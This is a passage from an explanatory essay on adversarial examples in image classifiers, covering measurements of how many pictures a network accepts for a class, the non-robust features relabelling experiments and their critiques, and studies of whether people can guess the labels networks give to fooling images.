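where x is a list of 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1. Mathematicians usually reserve "manifold" for smooth curves, surfaces and their higher-dimensional relatives. Here it means a region of picture space, which could be ragged or in many pieces. A robust network's region also leaves out many real horses, because robust networks are often less confident than that.

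### Collecting the samples

Nobody can list the pictures in such a region, so Salvatore and colleagues collected samples by gradient ascent, one per search. Each search starts from a new square of static, with every pixel value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. It then adjusts the pixels, keeping them within that range, until the confidence in "horse" reaches 90%.

Some robust networks needed a modified search. The search failed in two cases, including "horse" in a highly robust network. Like the fooling images of 2014, the samples may not be typical of the whole region.

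### Two measures of dimension

The participation ratio measures how many directions the samples spread in. A cloud of points has a set of perpendicular axes, starting with the one along which it is longest. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the points along these axes, the participation ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + λ₃² + …)

A round cloud in three dimensions, with variances of 1, 1 and 1, has a ratio of 9/3 = 3. A flat disc with variances of 1, 1 and 0 has a ratio of 2. A cigar-shaped cloud with variances of 4, 1 and 1 also has a ratio of 2 (36/18), because its long axis has more variance than the two short ones combined.

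The other measure divides each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to its nearest. If the points fill a d-dimensional shape evenly, this ratio exceeds a number μ with probability μ to the power −d. It is more than 2 for half the points on a line, a quarter of those on a flat sheet, and about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. Researchers find the d that best fits the observed ratios. In high dimensions even a million samples are too few, so the estimates are lower bounds.

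The two measures can disagree. When a sheet of paper is crumpled into a ball, the points on it spread along three axes, so their participation ratio is about 3. But each point's closest neighbours lie on the same small patch of paper, so the nearest-neighbour estimate is about 2.

The table gives the participation ratios for networks without robust training. For ImageNet, Salvatore and colleagues lowered the required confidence to 80%.

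| Network | Values per picture | Ratio for the network's samples | Ratio for photographs of a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CLIP, small pictures of a cat | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, full-size pictures | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

The volume of a shape usually grows exponentially with its dimension. A cube with sides of length 2 has a volume of 8 in three dimensions and about a thousand in ten. Salvatore and colleagues therefore read the gap between 10 and 3,060 dimensions as an exponential difference in how many pictures people and networks accept.

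### CLIP, static and gibberish

CLIP, a model from OpenAI, has no fixed set of labels. It turns a picture and a caption each into a list of numbers, or vector, and is trained so that the two vectors point in similar directions when the picture and caption belong together. The score for a match is the cosine of the angle between the vectors.

Salvatore and colleagues searched for pictures with a similarity of at least 0.6 to prompts such as "a photo of a bedroom". As a control, they used a prompt of random letters. The gibberish gave the same ratio as the real prompts, and all the samples looked like noise. CLIP assigns a direction to any text, including gibberish, and a search can find pictures with a similar direction. A high ratio is therefore not evidence that the network has a concept matching the prompt.

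Plain static, without any search, had a similarity of about 0.25 to short prompts for which photographs score about 0.3. CLIP's scores occupy a narrow range, so this small difference doesn't mean that static matches a prompt nearly as well as a photograph does. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that CLIP represents all pictures within one narrow cone of directions and all captions within another, so even a matching pair scores far below 1. Untrained networks also have such cones, even when their input is static.

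Small differences in similarity become large differences in probability in CLIP, because its training multiplies similarities by about 100 before applying softmax. Suppose a photograph has a similarity of 0.30 to a caption and a square of static has a similarity of 0.25. The scores would become 30 and 25, and softmax over the two would give the photograph a 99.3% probability of being the match.

CLIP can match static to a suitable description. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) used CLIP to compare ten famous artworks and an image of static with a list of captions. The artworks scored between 0.27 and 0.33 on their own titles. The static scored 0.12 to 0.18 on those titles, but 0.28 on the caption "Random noise image", as high as *The Starry Night* scored on its own title.

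A search can push the scores much higher. Freiberger and colleagues made one unrecognisable picture that scored about 0.54 on all ten titles. They suggest that only unnatural pictures can fully cross the gap between the two cones.

Salvatore and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.6 to stay well above the score of plain static, but it is also about twice the score of a typical matching photograph. CLIP's region for "a photo of a cat" at this threshold therefore probably contains almost no photographs of cats. Samples from that region score far above any ordinary photograph of a cat, so we can learn little from their spread about which pictures CLIP would normally label "cat".

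### Why a widely spread region might be close to everything

A random point in a room is usually closer to a sheet hanging across the room than to another random point. Salvatore and colleagues make this idea precise with a simplified model in which the network's region is an ellipsoid, a stretched or flattened ball, centred at a random point. If picture space has D dimensions and the ellipsoid has d, the average squared distance from a random picture to the ellipsoid is about

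(D − d)/6 + (max(0, √(d/6) − R))²

where R is the ellipsoid's typical half-width. The term (D − d)/6 covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no width at all. Two random values between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6, and there are D − d such directions. With D = 3,072, this term is about 509 for d = 20 and only 2 for d = 3,060. For comparison, two random squares of static have an average squared distance of 512.

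The rest of the formula covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has some width, but perhaps not enough to reach the picture. In the simulations, this kept the total at about 50 for ellipsoids of full dimension. If the ellipsoid is tiny, so that R is close to zero, the remaining term is d/6 and the total returns to 512 whatever d is, so having many dimensions brings a region close to everything only if the region is also wide.

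A squared distance of 50 is also too large to explain ordinary adversarial perturbations. If every pixel value changes by the usual limit of 8/255, the squared length of the change is about 3. The ellipsoids in the simulation are therefore about four times too far away, so the model illustrates the idea but doesn't predict how small a successful perturbation can be.

### The test on 18 networks

If the explanation is right, networks that resist perturbations should have regions with fewer dimensions, and those regions should be further from a random picture. Salvatore and colleagues tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, from a standard one with a robust accuracy of zero to some of the most robust available.

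Both predictions held. The participation ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, although nobody had trained the networks to lower it. The squared distance from static to the sample the search reached was close to zero for regions with the highest ratios and about 600 for those with the lowest. Distances from photographs were slightly shorter but followed the same pattern. Robust ImageNet networks also had lower ratios and longer distances.

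The most robust CIFAR-10 networks still had a ratio of about 250, compared with about 10 for photographs, and a nearest-neighbour estimate of about 150, compared with about 24. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that these networks remain exponentially misaligned with people, and that researchers will not solve adversarial examples until the two are aligned.

The result for distance is not very surprising, because a search should have to go further to change a robust network's label. The evidence would be stronger if the ratio predicted robustness among networks for which the search went equally far.

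### How much depends on the starting picture

A critic of the study reports in a blog post that the measured dimension depends heavily on where the search starts. When the critic started from squares of uniform colour instead of static, the participation ratio was about 3 and the nearest-neighbour estimate about 13. The critic doesn't believe those figures either, and uses them as evidence that the measures are unreliable here.

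The post doesn't explain why the starting picture matters so much, but a calculation suggests a reason. Plain static spreads equally in all directions, so its true participation ratio is 3,072. Measured on a finite number N of squares, the ratio comes out slightly lower, at about

3,072 / (1 + 3,072/N)

For a million squares that is 3,063. The samples from the standard network had a ratio of about 3,060, almost the same as the static they were made from. The search had hardly needed to change them, and they still had the flat spectrum of white noise, with equal amounts of coarse and fine detail.

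For a standard network, then, the ratio mostly describes the starting static. The search shows that a small change to nearly any square of static can make the network confidently label it a horse. This is the same sensitivity to small changes that the ratio was supposed to explain.

The starting picture may also explain part of the trend across the 18 networks. When a network is robust, the search has to change the static more, so the samples keep less of the static's spread and the ratio falls. The larger changes also make the ratios of robust networks more informative, because the samples depend more on the network.

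### Dimension and volume

In the strict mathematical sense, each of these regions has all 3,072 dimensions. A network's confidence changes continuously with the pixels, so if a picture gets 95%, every picture close enough to it, in any direction, gets more than 90%. The region therefore contains a small 3,072-dimensional ball, however robust the network is. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) similarly points out that even if photographs lie on a low-dimensional surface, the set of all pictures within a small distance of that surface has the dimension of the whole space.

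The participation ratio avoids this problem by measuring spread, but it ignores size. A ball with half the radius of another has the same ratio, though in 3,072 dimensions its volume is smaller by a factor with 925 digits. In the blog post, the critic also objects to treating dimension as volume. A region could consist of thin tubes or scattered specks that come close to every picture while filling very little of the space. The critic guesses that the real regions have a large volume, but says the study didn't test this.

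A simpler argument, not in the post, shows that a region can have a ratio near the maximum without filling nearly all of picture space. A picture can't get 90% confidence in two classes at once, so the ten regions of a CIFAR-10 network don't overlap. Together they fill at most the whole cube, so on average each fills at most a tenth of it, yet each can have a ratio of about 3,060.

Researchers could estimate the region's volume by testing a network on static. Squares with uniformly random pixels are a fair sample of the cube, so the fraction that the network calls "horse" with 90% confidence estimates how much of the cube the region fills. In the test by Goodfellow and colleagues, the network didn't confidently label any of 1,000 squares of static "horse". For a network like theirs, the region may fill well below 1% of the cube, even if a short search from most of those squares would find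 a picture that the network calls a horse.

A tiny fraction of all possible pictures could still be an enormous number. If a network called only one possible picture in a billion a horse, the number of pictures it accepted would have about 7,390 digits. People would see a horse in practically none of them, because nearly all possible pictures look like static. So a network probably does accept vastly more pictures than people do, though the participation ratio doesn't establish this.

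The network's "horse" category could be meaningful even if it included a large share of all possible pictures. About half of all possible pictures are brighter on the left than on the right, for example, and anyone can check whether a given picture is one of them.

### An earlier measurement with a different pattern

*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) uses a measure that takes some account of size. In three-dimensional space, a random line almost always misses another line but usually hits an endless flat sheet, because the line's one dimension and the sheet's two add up to three. The same rule holds in picture space, which here has 3,072 dimensions. If a random slice with 50 dimensions reliably meets a network's "horse" region, the region behaves as if it had at least 3,072 − 50 = 3,022 dimensions.

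Fort and colleagues took a training photograph from another class, chose a random slice through it, and searched only within that slice for a picture that the network would confidently assign to the target class. They increased the slice's dimension until the search reliably reached 50% confidence, and used that to estimate the dimension of the target class's region. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was above 3,000 for every class. A tiny region far from the photograph would have had a low estimate, because most slices would miss it. This result is better evidence than the participation ratio that the regions are extensive, and it doesn't depend on starting from static.

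But in these experiments, higher dimension was associated with better performance. Networks that were more robust to random noise and other distortions had regions of higher dimension, as did networks trained on more photographs. Networks trained on shuffled labels had regions of lower dimension. Salvatore and colleagues, however, found that networks more robust to adversarial perturbations had regions of lower dimension.

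The two findings are compatible because they concern different measures and different kinds of robustness. Together they make it hard to call a high dimension a defect in itself. A network that has learned something general about horses needs a region large enough to include horses it has never seen, which a network that has memorised arbitrary labels doesn't need.

### The human side of the comparison

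The figure of 10 for people comes from photographs of a single class, but people also recognise horses in drawings, in fog and on badly tuned televisions. A fair estimate of the human category would have to include noisy pictures like the ones people could still classify in Geirhos and colleagues' experiments.

The blog post raises this objection too. Adding noise too faint to notice is enough to give the set of acceptable pictures full dimension in the strict sense. The nearest-neighbour measure is especially sensitive to such noise because it uses only small distances. The participation ratio barely changes with faint noise, but it does change with strong noise around the object, which still leaves a cat easy to see. With pictures altered in these ways, the critic got about 250 from both measures.

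Adding noise to photographs can raise their participation ratio. Suppose the photographs have a ratio of 10, and we add independent noise to every pixel with the same total variance as the photographs. The total variance doubles, so the numerator of the formula quadruples. The denominator grows by only about 1%, because the noise is divided among 3,072 axes and its squared variances are tiny. The ratio therefore rises to about 40. Noise with four times the variance of the photographs would raise it to about 230, though people would then struggle to recognize many of the pictures.

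The human figure could therefore be anywhere from 10 to a few hundred, depending on which pictures count. The most robust networks' 250 falls within that range, so it is weak evidence that they accept too many pictures. The standard network's 3,060 is well outside it, but that figure reflects the starting static more than how many pictures the network accepts.

### Horses that people can see

The samples are more informative than their dimension. Those from the standard network all look like static. Salvatore and colleagues also show samples from three networks with increasing robust accuracy. At 43%, none are recognisable, and the participation ratios run from about 1,400 to 3,000. At 60%, a dog and a horse are recognisable, from regions with ratios of 307 and 289. At 71%, people can make out a horse, a dog and a deer, with ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

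These searches started from static, with no photographs to copy, so the shape of the horse must have come from the network. For these classes at least, the network's category includes something like the layout of the animal. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019) had already shown that robust networks could guide a search in this way. It started from ordinary pictures, raised the score for another class, and obtained images that resembled that class.

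Salvatore and colleagues call the recognisable samples "sparks of alignment" and connect them with low dimension. The participation ratio supports this connection, but the nearest-neighbour measure does not clearly support it. The nearest-neighbour estimate of dimension was 2,138 for the recognisable dog, from a network with 71% robust accuracy, while the lower bound for the unrecognisable frog, from a network with 43%, was 470. Most samples from robust networks were still unrecognisable. On average, the directions in which the samples varied most matched those of real photographs little better than chance.

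An unrecognisable sample is weaker evidence about a network than a recognisable one, because the search method may have caused the noise. Fort and Whitaker (*Direct Ascent Synthesis*, 2025) generated pictures with CLIP, whose samples in the other study all looked like noise. They built each picture as a sum of layers, ranging from a single block of colour to the full 224 by 224 pixels, and adjusted all the layers at once to match a caption. At each step they shifted the picture slightly and added random noise, so that only patterns that survived these changes could improve the match.

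The results were recognisable scenes, including an erupting volcano and Cambridge on a winter night. When Fort and Whitaker adjusted the pixels directly, they got the usual noise-like patterns. CLIP was the same in both cases, so it must give high scores to both recognisable pictures and noise, and the search method determines which kind it finds. The layered search favours natural-looking pictures, but it contains no pictures of volcanoes, so it can't have supplied the volcano.

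A recognisable horse doesn't show that a network draws the border of the category where people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues tested this with four robust ImageNet networks in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026). They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which the networks disagreed. One network might confidently call a picture a lion while another called it a golden retriever. Sixty people then chose between the two labels.

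Each of the four networks agreed with people's choices on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures designed to make it disagree with another network, where guessing would give 50%. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time. The networks had to average about 50%, because when two networks chose different labels, a person could agree with only one of them. A single network could still have scored well above 50%, but people didn't consistently agree with any of the four.

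A fairer comparison is with 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs, because these pictures were deliberately difficult. The robust networks had clearly learned some of the human categories, but ordinary disagreement between people does not fully explain their errors on contested pictures.

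## A classifier trained on labels that look wrong

Searches on standard networks produce noise-like pictures. These might reflect accidents of one network's weights, or they might contain clues, invisible to people, that help identify real horses. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) looked for such clues in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* by training a network on photographs whose labels all seemed wrong.

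### Weak clues that add up

Ilyas and colleagues call any number computed from a picture a feature, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. For two classes, they write the label y as 1 or −1, and they shift and scale each feature f so that it averages zero and has a variance of one. A feature is useful if the average of

y × f(x)

is clearly above zero over pictures x from the same source as the training set. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even after someone has changed each picture, within a size limit, in the way that does the feature most harm. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. It helps to predict the label of an ordinary photograph, but a small perturbation can make it point to the wrong one.

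Such features can be very weak individually. Suppose that 1,000 pixels each tend to be slightly brighter in photographs of horses than in photographs of frogs, that each identifies the animal correctly 53% of the time, and that their errors are independent. In a photograph of a horse, about 530 pixels will indicate "horse", with a standard deviation of about 16, so a majority vote is right about 97% of the time.

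If each pixel's brightness varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 64 steps out of 255, the averages for horses and frogs are only about 10 steps apart, too little to notice in any one photograph. If every pixel moves 8 steps towards the frog average, which is within the usual limit for CIFAR-10, each pixel is right only 48% of the time and the vote only about 10%. If each pixel instead moves 8 steps in a random direction, the vote is still right about 97% of the time. Real pixels are far from independent, so a real network would need more complicated features, but the same clues could make it both accurate and fragile.

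### The relabelling experiment

Ilyas and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way. They then chose a wrong target class for most of the training photographs and altered each one in 100 small gradient steps to make the network assign it that class. They limited the total change to a length of 0.5, which is about 2 brightness steps per value if spread evenly over a picture's 3,072 values. They replaced each photograph's label with the target class, trained a new network from scratch on the relabelled pictures alone, and tested it on untouched photographs with their original labels.

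The training set had two versions. In one, the target class was random. In the other, it was always the next class on the list. In CIFAR-10, horse follows frog and ship follows horse, so every picture of a frog was labelled "horse" and every picture of a horse was labelled "ship". A person who learned the names from these pictures would get every test photograph wrong.

The table gives the new networks' accuracy on ordinary test photographs. The second column comes from the same experiment on nine broad ImageNet classes.

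| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, next class on the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new network's success on the test photographs suggests that some of the patterns added to the frog pictures also occur in photographs of horses. If the perturbations had exploited only quirks of the first network, the new network would have learned patterns that don't distinguish real horses from real frogs, and it would have failed on those photographs.

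The second version also allows a comparison of how much the new network relied on these patterns and on the visible animals, because both predicted the training labels well. The network gave 43.7% of test photographs their original label and 16.2% the next label on the list, so it relied more on the patterns that people can't see.

When Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network to make the perturbations, the result reversed. The new network gave only 5.8% of test photographs the original label and 65.5% the next label, much as a person would have. Small perturbations rarely change a robust network's label, so these perturbations had added few useful patterns to the pictures.

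The networks trained with random targets also reached 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of similar photographs, and those trained with fixed targets reached 44%. The researchers are therefore unlikely to have tuned their methods to peculiarities of the original test set. New networks of other designs also learned from the relabelled pictures. The designs that learned more from them were easier to fool with perturbations made for the ResNet-50, as we would expect if the networks shared the same fragile features.

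### Could visible features explain the result?

A perturbation can also slightly strengthen features that people can see. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random labels have no correlation with this feature at first, but perturbing a picture towards "cat" might raise it by 0.1, creating a weak correlation that a new network could learn. In the fixed-target version, such a small change can't help because the feature already points strongly to the wrong label, and adding 0.1 won't reverse that.

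In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured this effect with ten simple features taken from a robust linear classifier. A linear classifier using only those features reached 23.5% accuracy when trained on the random-target pictures and 6.8% when trained on the fixed-target ones, where guessing would give 10%. Visible features may therefore account for some of the 63.3% accuracy in the random version, and Goh's figure is only a lower bound on their contribution. The 43.7% in the fixed version is better evidence for invisible features.

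*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) raises a separate objection, that the definition can count a useful, robust feature mixed with a useless, fragile one as useful and non-robust. Such a mixture wouldn't be a newly discovered clue to horses. But a perturbation would flip only its useless part, so a network trained on the fixed-target pictures would learn the wrong names. The experiment therefore supports a stronger claim than the definition does.

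### Perturbations that teach nothing useful

The result depends on how the perturbations are made. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, adjusted photographs so that one network would give the target label while ten others, trained from different random weights, would keep the original label. The method fooled the chosen network about 99% of the time. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with these photographs and with ones perturbed in the ordinary way.

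| Perturbations | Target label from a fresh network | New network: original label | New network: next label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, at most 8/255 per value | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, at most 8/255 per value | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, length at most 2.5 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, length at most 2.5 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations exploited flaws specific to one network and hardly ever fooled a fresh one. Networks trained on the perturbed images learned to give the visible animals the wrong names. Even with ordinary perturbations, under the 8/255 limit, the new network classified images by the visible animals more often than by the hidden patterns. The preference for invisible patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found is therefore not general.

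Nakkiran also made a network extremely fragile using data with no subtle clues. The pictures were nearly all black or nearly all white, with a little pixel noise, and a tenth of them had the wrong label. A simple rule could tell the black pictures from the white ones even after large changes. A ResNet-18 trained until it had memorised the wrong labels changed its answer on almost all test pictures when each pixel moved by at most 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. Stopping training after one pass through the pictures gave a robust network.

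*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) replies that the original team never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features. It adds that Nakkiran's perturbations neither transferred nor taught a new network anything useful, as the team's account would predict. This seems a fair reply, but it leaves open how many perturbations involve useful features and how many don't.

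Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tried to distinguish perturbations that alter features networks share from those that exploit a flaw in the attacked network. They ran each picture through four other networks of the same design, before and after the perturbation, and compared the change in output with the typical difference between real pictures of the two classes. A large change suggests that the perturbation altered shared features, and almost no change suggests a flaw. A sizable share of successful perturbations exploited such flaws when their size was tightly limited, but most altered shared features when the limit was larger.

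Crawford and colleagues also flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the perturbed pictures slightly. Pictures with ordinary perturbations kept their target label 95% of the time. Those made by Nakkiran's method went back to the original label 86% of the time, so flaws of this kind depend on exact pixel positions and colours. The comparison between networks is limited because networks of the same design could share a flaw as well as a genuine clue.

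### Learning from a network's mistakes

Wrong labels can be useful even without perturbations. Wallace (*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, 2019) briefly trained a network on CIFAR-10, to about 63% accuracy, then used it to relabel the training photographs and kept only the 18,768 it labelled wrongly. A new network trained only on these photographs and their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set.

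In a second experiment, a network that read handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothing, calling a dress an "8", for example. A new network trained only on these pictures and labels then read 91% of real digits correctly. Wallace argues that the labels pass on information about the network that produced them, and that the experiment with perturbed photographs is a special case of this.

Engstrom and colleagues accept that the first network passes on its features, but argue that this restates their own hypothesis. If that network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it may label a horse on grass "frog". A new network trained on this mislabeled picture will also associate green with frogs, which helps it recognize real frogs. The first network can pass on a useful feature only if it has one. The labels on Nakkiran's pictures also matched the first network's output, yet the pictures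 didn't pass on its ability to classify photographs.

Wallace's digit experiment still matters for the information test because it shows that a network's labels on odd pictures can be informative about the network without being informative about what the pictures show. The label "8" gave people no useful information about a dress, but a new network trained on thousands of such labels and pictures learned a great deal about how the first one recognised an 8.

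### Other kinds of training

If the hidden patterns are real properties of horses, they might also help networks that learn in other ways. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested three methods that don't use labels. One learns to match altered copies of the same picture (contrastive learning), one fills in masked patches, and one removes added noise. The researchers used each method to train networks on pictures rebuilt to contain mainly the features of either a standard classifier or a robust one, then used a linear readout to measure how well the networks could classify photographs.

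On CIFAR-10, robust features gave at least 79% of the accuracy that ordinary photographs gave with every method, while non-robust features gave as little as 31%. On a harder set with 200 classes, noise removal reached 14% of its usual accuracy with non-robust features and 86% with robust ones. Training with labels reached 65% and 88%, respectively.

Each training method also had its own fragile patterns. Li and colleagues turned noise into pictures that a contrastive network treated much like real photographs. Another contrastive network trained on these pictures reached 60% accuracy, but a network trained on them in the ordinary way, with labels, reached only 19%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training and not "real" features.

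That conclusion goes further than the results. A pattern can be a reliable clue to the label "horse" without helping a network fill in missing patches, just as a barcode identifies a product but doesn't help anyone draw it. The features in the main comparison also came from a network trained with labels, which gave that kind of training an advantage. But the results do narrow what the sharing test shows, because networks of different designs share many of these patterns when they are trained in the same way, while networks trained in other ways use them much less.

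### Useful on some photographs, misleading on others

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the random-target experiment on five collections of medical images. The new networks again did well above chance on all five. On tissue slides, for example, they scored 59%, where guessing would give 11%. Mouton and colleagues didn't run the fixed-target version, so some of this accuracy may come from visible features.

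They also compared standard networks with robust ones, which rely less on fragile patterns. On retinal scans, the standard network scored 83% and the robust one 73%. When the scans were blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded, the standard network averaged 28% and the robust one 61%. So the fragile patterns were useful on scans like those in training but much less reliable on degraded ones.

Non-robust features can also mislead a network on unaltered photographs. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies ordinary test pictures on which robust networks do better than standard ones and traces the difference to these features. If each clue is right only 53% of the time, some horse photographs will happen to contain many clues to "frog".

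### Real patterns or artefacts?

The debate so far has mostly been about whether non-robust features are real patterns or flaws in a network. One philosopher argued in 2020 that some might instead be artefacts, regular patterns that arise from the way an instrument interacts with the world. For example, the pitch of a train's horn seems to fall as the train passes, although the horn doesn't change. Listeners who don't know why will draw the wrong conclusion about the horn, but once they understand the cause, they can use the change in pitch to calculate the train's speed.

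An artefact can be both predictive and misleading. For example, when engineers approximate a sudden jump in a signal by adding smooth waves, the sum overshoots near the jump. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump but never removes it. Engineers can use the overshoot to locate the jump, but not to measure the signal's height there, so whether to keep it depends on what they want to know.

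A non-robust feature might similarly get its form from a network's design and training, yet still help to predict which photographs show horses. Or it might be a pattern in the photographs that people can't detect. Many animals have four types of colour receptor and can see real contrasts in a bird's feathers that are invisible to most people.

The philosopher suggests applying many different methods to the same data, because a pattern that keeps appearing is less likely to be an artefact of any one method. Li and colleagues' results come close to such a test and somewhat favour the artefact view. But a method may miss a faint pattern because its task doesn't require it, so the results don't settle the matter. Either way, the fixed-target experiment is good evidence that some of these patterns predict the labels of untouched photographs, so they pass the information test there.

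### From perturbed photographs to static

A feature's usefulness depends on a set of labelled pictures. In the example with 1,000 pixels, slight brightness at each pixel is a clue to "horse" because horse photographs tend to be brighter there. In static, each pixel is equally likely to point to "horse" or "frog". About 3% of static squares will have at least 530 pixels pointing to "horse", as many as a typical horse photograph. The label on such a square reflects only a coincidence among the pixels, because no horse affected them.

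In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues started from random noise and changed it until a standard network's last inner layer responded much as it did to a chosen training photograph. They gave the result that photograph's label. The finished pictures didn't resemble the photographs, yet a new network trained only on them correctly classified 45.6% of real test photographs. Unlike unadjusted static, the pictures contained information about real objects, because the researchers had used real photographs to make them.

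Labels on unadjusted static contain much less information. Borji and Lin could build only a weak classifier of photographs from them. Engstrom and colleagues cite a failed attempt to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its labels on random noise alone.

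## Whether people see anything in the same pictures

The patterns that Ilyas and colleagues added to photographs were too faint for people to notice. Everything in a fooling image is visible, and someone told that a network labelled an orange-yellow blob "bagel" may well agree that it looks a bit like one. It is harder to say whether people could guess the label without being told, and whether a correct guess would mean that they saw what the network responded to.

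### Guessing the network's label

Zhou and Firestone told people that a machine had named a set of pictures, sometimes surprisingly, and asked them to guess the names it had given. Most of the experiments had about 200 participants. In the first, they saw 48 of the patterned fooling images from 2014, each with AlexNet's label and a label picked at random from the other 47 images. They chose AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

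A person might prefer "bagel" to "pinwheel" for an orange-yellow blob just because of its colour. The second experiment therefore offered AlexNet's first and second choices, such as "bagel" and "pretzel", and agreement with the first choice fell to 62%. The third showed all 48 labels at once. Zhou and Firestone then repeated it without telling people about the machine, and asked only, "What is this?" Agreement was about 10% both times, compared with 2% for guessing, so people did not need to think about how machines classify images to do better than chance.

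The fourth experiment used eight static-like images. On each trial, people saw one label, such as "robin", beside five photographs of robins, and chose the image that best matched the label. They picked the right image 29% of the time, compared with 12.5% expected from guessing, and did better on later trials.

The other experiments used digits with a few altered pixels, photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, and computer models of objects with misleading textures. Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many people beat chance. The average agreement in the table comes from Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), who reanalysed the data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*

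| Pictures | Options | Chance | Average agreement | People above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned fooling images | Network's label or a random one | 50% | 74% | 98% |
| Patterned fooling images | Network's first or second choice | 50% | 62% | 91% |
| Patterned fooling images | 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 2% | 10% | 88% |
| Patterned fooling images | 48 labels, "What is this?" | 2% | 10% | 90% |
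| Static-like images | Eight pictures for one label | 12.5% | 29% | 81% |
| Altered digits | Nine other digits | 11% | 16% | 89% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch | Network's label or a random one | 50% | 73% | 87% |
| Objects with misleading textures | Network's label or a random one | 50% | 60% | 83% |

The last two columns give very different impressions. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, a person who guesses will match the network once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, along with half of those who had exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that 45% of people would be counted as agreeing just by guessing. The actual figures of 88% and 90% are well above that, so the effect is real. But none of the 335 people in those two experiments agreed with AlexNet on even half of the pictures.

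Agreement also varied greatly from picture to picture. One fooling image labelled "chainlink fence" looks like a chain-link fence, and most people said so. For 21 of the 48 pictures, agreement was no better than chance. AlexNet's label was among people's five most common answers for 63% of the pictures, compared with about 10% expected from guessing. Its average rank was only ninth or tenth because it ranked much lower on the remaining pictures.

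### What the other options do

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using a visible feature to rule out labels and then guessing among the rest. One fooling image, for example, contains a fluorescent orange curve, and AlexNet labels it "volcano". If the alternatives are a computer keyboard, a penguin and a baseball, "volcano" is an easy choice. The researchers instead offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which can contain an orange curve.

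They did the same for ten pictures, with four labels each. When the three alternatives were drawn at random from the original list, people chose AlexNet's label 49.8% of the time. When the alternatives fitted the picture, this fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance. AlexNet had chosen its label for each picture with more than 99% confidence from all 1,000 labels, including the ones people chose instead.

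Any figure for agreement between people and a network depends on the options people are given. One could object that this comparison is rigged, because agreement has to fall to about chance if an experimenter picks alternatives that suit a picture as well as the network's label does. But random alternatives are no more neutral, because they make the network's label stand out. The experiment is most useful for identifying what people got from the picture, which was the colour and shape of the curve and very little else.

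How often people agree with the network's labels also depends on which pictures they see. The 2014 searches had produced five fooling images for each category, and Zhou and Firestone used one of them. Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which of the five looked most and least like the category, then showed the two extremes to new groups with random alternatives. Agreement was far above chance for the best pictures and below chance for the worst. The low agreement on the worst pictures is unsurprising, since other people had already rated them the least like the category. But AlexNet was equally confident about both sets, so its confidence did not depend on whatever made one picture look more like a penguin than another.

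The two groups got different results for static. Dujmović and colleagues made their own static-like images by sampling each pixel independently, then following the gradient until AlexNet or ResNet-18 had more than 99% confidence in a chosen label. People saw three of these images beside five photographs of the target and tried to pick the match. They did no better than chance overall, and they matched no single image significantly more often than chance. In another experiment, people also performed at chance on the static-like digit images from 2014.

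The difference probably comes from how the researchers made the pictures. Zhou and Firestone note that each of their eight squares seems, on close inspection, to contain a small "object", often near the centre. Pixel-by-pixel evolution apparently left a trace that people could use, whereas gradient ascent from fresh static did not. The running example, a square of static that a search has pushed to "horse" with 99% confidence, is more like the gradient-ascent pictures, so on this evidence people would see nothing in it.

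### When several networks agree

Zhou and Firestone propose that people will tend to see a resemblance when the noise is visible, the picture fools several networks, and the attacked network classifies ordinary pictures as well as people do. Dujmović and colleagues tested pictures that meet at least the second of these conditions. From 10,000 fooling images, they chose 20 to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label with high confidence.

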